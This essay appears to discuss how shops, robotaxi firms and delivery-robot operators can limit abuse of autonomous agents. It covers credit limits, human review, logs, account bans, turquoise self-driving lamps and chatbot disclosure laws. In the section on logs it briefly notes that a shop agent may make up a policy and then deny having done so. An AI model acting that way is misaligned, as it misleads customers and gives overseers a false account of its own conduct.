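Limits on what an agent can give away work no matter who is asking. If a customer can get at most a $5 credit, a 1% chance of success is worth five cents. Anthropic tried controls of this kind in a working shop by letting its agent, Claudius, see its costs and take payment before ordering. It made other changes as well, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. A limit also has to cover every way of giving money away, or customers who can no longer get discounts will ask for refunds.

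Human approval suits requests that are too unusual for a fixed limit. If an agent handles 1,000 requests a day and refers 2% of them to a person, at three minutes each, the reviews take one person an hour a day, which preserves most of the savings from automation. Approval may also deter customers if they know that a named member of staff will reply while they wait. The live calls in Zurich suggest this, but the Project Vend reports contain no test of it.

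Human reviewers can stop a bad decision that an agent brings to them, but they can do little about misconduct the agent fails to notice. In August 2026, Andon Market's AI manager, Luna, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Andon Labs' staff reviewed and carried out the recommendation. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written months earlier, and made the recommendation only after staff told it to search for the policy. When a customer makes a false claim, the more likely problem is likewise that the agent fails to notice.

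Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone at the shop, so a worker with a grievance has a company to pursue. Customers also need someone they can hold responsible. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Going by the cash games, naming the responsible company probably does little to make customers behave better, but naming a particular owner who pays for the agent's mistakes might do more.

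*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that show which agent is involved in an exchange and can include details of who is responsible for it. The paper also discusses logs of what agents do. For a shop, the more useful identifier is the one on the customer's agent, because a thousand polite requests that seem to come from different people may all come from one person. The identifier could be a number that a bank or another trusted company can trace to a customer if there is a dispute, so the shop need not learn the customer's name. But honest shoppers are the most likely to use identifiers, so a shop would have to decide how to treat agents without one.

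A log supports a later claim by recording what the customer said, what the agent promised and what information it had at the time. It also protects customers, because an agent may make up a policy and then deny having done so. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies the idea to shopping agents by having customers sign a digital record of what the agent may buy. That record can help settle disputes over who authorised a purchase, but it is less clear that keeping records would deter anyone. In Project Vend, the messaging service kept a written record, but employees still played tricks because they expected no consequences. Being recorded also didn't stop the man who egged robotaxis, of whom the Denver police had plenty of video.

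Refusing to serve repeat offenders penalizes them without involving a court, and ordinary retailers already do it. Amazon, for example, has closed the accounts of customers who returned too many goods. In the one-lane bridge game, many drivers stopped bullying the self-driving car once it had made them wait. Claudius got a customer database in its second phase, but Anthropic does not mention Claudius using it to turn anyone away.

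Suppose a shop closes an account after three failed attempts to cheat, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and success is worth $100. Each account then gives a cheat about a 3% chance of winning, worth about $3. If opening another account takes more than $3 worth of time, deposits or identity checks, cheating is no longer worthwhile. If new accounts are free, a cheat can open 100 of them, and the limit has little effect. Refusing to serve cheats therefore depends on identifiers that are hard to replace, and software can open accounts much faster than a person can.

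The shop will also refuse some people by mistake. If 100 of its 10,000 customers are cheats, and the system correctly flags 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it will flag 95 cheats and 198 honest customers. About two thirds of the people it flags will therefore be honest. The shop could let everyone it flags appeal to a member of staff. At three minutes each, hearing all 293 appeals would take nearly 15 hours.

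## What rules on disclosure should require

People near an unattended machine may want to know whether it is a machine, whether a person is watching it, and who is responsible for what it does. A rule can require any one of these disclosures without the others. A robotaxi with a company logo is clearly a machine that belongs to someone, but a pedestrian can't tell whether anyone is watching through its cameras. A customer typing to an airline's help desk knows which company is responsible but may not know whether a person or software is answering.

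Telling people that they are dealing with a machine gives them a better idea of what to expect, but probably won't make them treat it well. In laboratory experiments, people cooperated less once they thought their partner was a bot, and labels on cars had small effects that depended on how the cars drove. The main reason to require this disclosure is that people are entitled to know.

Telling people that someone is watching seems more likely to deter misconduct. The watcher probably has to be present at the time and able to respond, judging by the coin tosses in Zurich and the studies of street cameras.

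Naming whoever is responsible for a machine gives an injured pedestrian or a misled customer someone to contact. Judging by the cash games, it probably does little to deter mistreatment of the machine. An angry resident who has a phone number to call might complain instead of kicking the robot, as Kiwibot's chief executive seems to have hoped in Berkeley, but nobody appears to have measured whether this happened.

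### Marked and unmarked cars

In 2016 Volvo planned to put 100 self-driving cars on British roads by 2018. Marketplace's *Volvo is leaving its driverless cars unmarked to avoid bullying* (2016) reported that they would look identical to ordinary Volvos. Erik Coelingh, Volvo's senior technical leader, told The Observer that other drivers might brake hard or drive erratically to make a marked car give way. Highways Magazine also quotes him as saying it would be scientifically interesting to mark some cars and not others, and that he expected people to react differently.

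Marketplace supported the worry with a London School of Economics survey of nearly 12,000 European drivers, though few of them could have encountered a self-driving car. Researchers have since run versions of Coelingh's experiment on a closed road and in a simulator, where drivers took the smallest gaps in front of marked cars that drove defensively, so he was probably right about cautious cars.

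Volvo could keep its self-driving cars inconspicuous, but people can recognize today's robotaxis by their sensors and empty seats, so a label adds little. A label would matter more on a privately owned car that sometimes drives itself with its owner at the wheel. It would also matter more on future robotaxis if sensors shrink until the cars look like any others, as predicted in HERE's *Debate worth having*.

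### Turquoise lamps

A sticker can show that a car is able to drive itself, but only something like a lamp can show that it is doing so now. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, traces the debate to 2011, when Nevada was drafting its regulations. Smith says Bruce Breslow, the director of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called the proposed signal the "Bresbulb". The engineering standards body SAE later recommended turquoise marker lamps.

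Mercedes-Benz adopted the lamps for Drive Pilot, which drives the car in some conditions while the person in the driver's seat does something else but stays ready to take over. The company argues that the lamps help police see whether the driver is allowed to do other things. Here the lamps correct a false impression of supervision, because people outside see someone at the wheel and might assume that person is watching the road, when they may be reading.

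| Place | Position on the lamps | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Allowed on production cars, beginning with a 2026 Mercedes model | The permit lasts until the law changes |
| California | Allowed on Mercedes test cars under an experimental permit | A Mercedes employee sits in the driver's seat; lamps stay off on the road when the system is off |
| United Nations | Draft regulation under discussion | Each country may require or prohibit the lamps |
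| Great Britain | Government advisers recommended labels and status signals in 2022 | Signals for vehicles that people also drive conventionally |

The Nevada entry comes from Electrek's *If you see a Mercedes EQS with turquoise lights, it’s driving itself* (2023). California's conditions appear in the California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024), according to which the permit is meant for studying how other road users interact with the lamps. The results would be valuable because researchers could use lamps on cars with a visible person inside to separate people's response to automation from their response to an empty seat.

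Proposals in the UN work have shifted on how much to require. TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025) records that French and Japanese experts wanted lamps visible from every direction to all road users, including pedestrians, and not only to the police. Draft specifications from June 2026, as summarised by the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, made front and rear lamps mandatory. By September, GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a working draft from a group of vehicle-lighting experts, covered installation only "if fitted" and tentatively allowed countries to ban the lamps' use.

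GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) describes a proposal that lists social acceptance, easier enforcement and smoother passage for emergency vehicles as reasons for the lamps. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that when the UN's working party on vehicle lighting discussed a first draft of the regulation, Japan wanted to finish it without delay, while the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the lamps' colour.

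Under the proposals, a car's lamps would come on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. The lamps could therefore switch off as a car crossed a border, even though it was still driving itself. In either country, people could rely on a lit lamp to mean that the car was driving itself, but they could not assume that a human was driving if the lamp was off.

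A lit turquoise lamp is a reliable sign that a car is driving itself only if other cars do not use the colour. Smith saw turquoise lights in Chinese showrooms on cars that could only assist a driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of the cars on a street are driving themselves with turquoise lamps on, and another 2% have turquoise lights for decoration. Only one in three turquoise-lit cars is then driving itself, and a police officer who sees someone asleep behind the wheel of one should assume that person is supposed to be driving. Regulators need to reserve the colour before decorative lights spread, whether or not they require the lamps.

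Britain has taken a similar approach to marketing terms. CCAV, the government's unit for self-driving vehicles, asked in its consultation *Automated vehicles* which terms should apply only to vehicles that meet the official self-driving standard. The UK government (2026) has since made regulations protecting those terms. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the rest of the new regime, including vehicle authorisation, in the second half of 2027.

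### The arguments over labels

The public wants labels much more than specialists do. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) reports that 86% of 4,860 people surveyed in Britain at the end of 2021 agreed that "it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself", compared with 46% of 80 experts. Most of the experts were people the researchers knew or had heard of through their contacts, so 46% is only a rough guide to expert opinion. The statement was also easy to agree with because it mentioned no drawbacks.

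Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who co-wrote the survey, is a prominent advocate of telling people what they are dealing with. In a passage quoted by HERE, Stilgoe writes that an engineer may care only about how a vehicle behaves, but "others will want to know who or what is in control". Stilgoe also contributed to the UK government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), which recommends clear labels, as well as signals on vehicles that people sometimes drive themselves.

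Safety is the most practical argument for labels, since people can leave more room for a car they know may stop unexpectedly. But a lamp used as a label does not help people who cannot see it. Nordhoff and colleagues cite research in which people considered being able to identify automated vehicles critical, but not enough for those with impaired vision.

Advocates also argue that people sharing a road with a test car are part of an experiment and should be able to consent. A label is a poor way to get consent, because a pedestrian who sees it on an approaching car has no practical way to refuse. The British advisers also proposed that companies consult local people before a trial and use the results to help decide where, when and how fast the cars drive. That comes closer to consent, although companies can still go ahead when some people object.

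Labels can also help people learn by letting them connect what a car did with what kind of car it was. Unfortunately, from the same experience, people learn to push in as well as to expect abrupt stops. In the British survey, 77% wanted self-driving vehicles to drive more cautiously than humans, which would make pushing in easier.

The main argument against labelling autonomous cars is that people will exploit them. Another, reported by HERE, is that a label might shift blame for a crash from the manufacturer to the driver who failed to make allowances. Lawmakers can deal with this by stating that a label does not change anyone's liability. Critics also worry that labels will distract drivers and distort test data, because people who recognise the cars will not drive normally around them. The worry about data is a reason to test some cars unmarked for a limited period, but a weak reason to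 leave them unmarked permanently, since they will eventually have to cope with people who recognise them.

### What chatbots must disclose

For software, the European Union has the broadest rule. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The rule doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

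The duty applies whatever the system's risk category and took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Massa, Grech and Scicluna, of the law firm WH Partners, say the Act's enforcement provisions took effect the same day. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?* reports that EU member states gave final approval on 29 June to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The package did not change the start date of the chatbot duty.

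Article 50 separately requires AI-generated content to be marked so that software can detect it, but systems already on the market had a grace period. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* says this period ended on 2 December 2026, so both duties were in force by 5 December. The European Commission published guidelines in July, and Ropes & Gray warns that exceptions that seem to apply under the Act may be narrower in the guidelines. A company that thinks its chatbot is "obviously" a machine would therefore be safer telling users that it is one.

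California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the conversation and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that they are using a bot is protected from liability. Because the law covers only intentional deception aimed at a sale or a vote, it may not apply to a refund chatbot with a human name.

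Newer state laws fill some of the gaps. Since January 2026, a second California law has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are AI if a reasonable person might think they are human. Operators must also repeat this disclosure at least every three hours to users they know to be minors. The law exempts customer-service bots. A 2025 Maine law does cover ordinary commerce, requiring businesses to disclose a chatbot that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah requires many businesses to disclose their use of AI when a customer clearly asks.

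Customers can't learn from any of these disclosures whether staff are reading the chat or who will correct a mistake. The disclosures also protect people, not software, so a shop run entirely by an AI agent gains nothing from Article 50 when a customer sends another agent to bargain with it. The agent identifiers discussed earlier would be more useful in that case.

Disclosure doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation, since people cooperated with an openly artificial partner in 84% of rounds after a short chat. Companies may still object that it makes customers less cooperative, but any cooperation they would keep by not disclosing depends on a false belief. Early disclosure, as in the EU, also avoids the resentment a customer may feel on learning halfway through that they are dealing with a machine.

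### What regulators ask about remote staff

Regulators have paid more attention to whether someone is responsible for a driverless vehicle than to whether pedestrians know that someone is. Under Britain's planned rules, a licensed operator must oversee every journey in which a vehicle drives itself with nobody on board ready to take over. Operators that break the rules can be fined or lose their licence. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), they can also face prosecution for misleading regulators about safety.

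Someone can oversee a journey without watching it. Under the British law, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in driving". If a sign says that a remote human is ready to take over the driving, either the sign is false or the vehicle is not legally travelling autonomously at that moment. Remote staff could still watch for vandals, because speaking to someone or calling the police is not driving.

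California has focused on emergencies. A law that took effect in July 2026 requires driverless-car companies to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and to fit their cars with a voice link to remote staff. Police and firefighters can use the link to get a car moved, but it does little to help a pedestrian find out who is watching.

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that some of the company's remote staff worked in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey had begun asking robotaxi companies how many such workers they had, where they were and what they did. Waymo told him that about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer questions from cars that are unsure what to do. Waymo could truthfully say that people support its cars, but telling a pedestrian that someone is watching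 the car in front of them would be misleading.

Some US states already require delivery robots to display who runs them. In Ohio, a robot may use the pavement only if an operator is actively controlling or monitoring it. It must also carry a unique number and the name and contact details of the company operating it. But "monitoring" could mean that a worker watches one video feed continuously or waits for alerts from dozens of robots.

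In the British survey, 81% of drivers wanted someone in a self-driving vehicle who could take over, yet 69% of respondents worried that this person might not react fast enough. An honest disclosure should therefore explain what the remote staff can do, such as "Staff can see and speak to you if you press this button".

### Claiming that someone is watching

A company might be tempted to claim more supervision than it provides. Damage to buses in north-east England fell even though few of them had working cameras, which suggests that such a claim can be effective. The working cameras helped make the claim believable, because children heard about the consequences.

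The effect of a "monitored" sign on a robot should wear off as people test it, unless there are real consequences. To use invented figures, suppose a teenager thinks there is a 50% chance that the sign is true, and that if it is, staff will respond to 80% of kicks. After one kick with no response, the teenager should put the chance that the sign is true at about 17% (0.1 / 0.6). After two, it should be about 4%. The teenager's friends may learn the same lesson from a video without kicking anything. If staff respond reliably, each response makes the sign more believable.

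A false claim of human supervision can also hurt people who believe it. Bystanders who see someone attack an occupied robotaxi may leave the problem to staff who aren't watching, and a passenger may stay in the car expecting help that never comes. These harms are a reason to prohibit such claims even if the claims deter vandals.

Without lying, companies can keep some of the uncertainty that made the bus cameras effective. The notice "Staff may be watching" is true if workers check robots at random, and an offender cannot tell which robots they are checking. The regulator should ask how often workers check, because the notice would be technically true even if they watched each robot for only a minute a month.

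### Three labels for one delivery robot

Suppose a city is choosing among three rules for a small delivery robot. The first requires no label, the second requires the word "autonomous", and the third requires the word "monitored", the operating company's name and a telephone number. In the table, "measured" means that evidence on the point exists, though not from comparing these labels.

| | No label | "Autonomous" | "Monitored", with operator and number |
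|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that a human is in control** | Common: 41 of 62 relevant TikTok comments (measured) | Less common (guess) | More common (guess) |
| **Playful testing** | Some people step in front of robots (measured) | More at first (guess) | Less if staff speak up quickly (guess) |
| **Help for a stuck robot** | People helped in all 12 cases in San José (measured) | Little change (guess) | More calls, but perhaps fewer people who help directly (guess) |
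| **Damage** | 2% of deliveries at most in companies' own figures (measured, with differing definitions) | Little change or slightly more (guess) | Less; monitored cameras reduce crime in car parks (measured), but their effect on robots is a guess |
| **Complaints and claims** | Harder to direct to the right company | Harder to direct to the right company | Easier, provided someone answers |

"Autonomous" looks like the worst word to use in a disclosure. Many people assume that a human is controlling a delivery robot, and they may behave better because of it. The word would remove that assumption without giving them another reason to treat the robot well. It also adds little, since nobody mistakes a delivery robot for a person. If the word is accurate, people may still be entitled to know that, but a city should not expect the disclosure to protect the robots.

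Rules should require a robot to display its operating company's name and phone number, even if this deters nobody from mistreating it, because a person the robot has knocked over needs to know whom to call. Displaying a remote worker's name instead might make the human behind the robot seem more real, but it would also expose that worker to harassment. The label "Monitored" should be optional, and a company should be allowed to use it only if it meets a published standard, such as having a person answer within 30 seconds.

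Meeting that standard costs money. Suppose 100 robots make 1,000 deliveries a day, an average incident costs $100, and an extra worker to answer calls costs $240 a day. If the label halves the number of incidents, the savings cover the cost of the worker only if there would otherwise be at least 4.8 incidents a day, or 0.48% of deliveries. Serve's 0.11% is below that and Kiwibot's 2% is well above it, though the two companies count different things. A company that already has enough remote staff could add the label for little more than the price of a sticker.

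The city could replace most of the guesses with data by assigning the three labels to robots at random. If people damage robots on 0.1% of deliveries and a label halves that, the city would need about 47,000 deliveries with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The fleet of 100 would take nearly five months to make that many. People who see "monitored" on one robot may assume it applies to all of them, as the schoolchildren did with the buses. It would therefore be better to assign labels by neighbourhood, although that would take longer.
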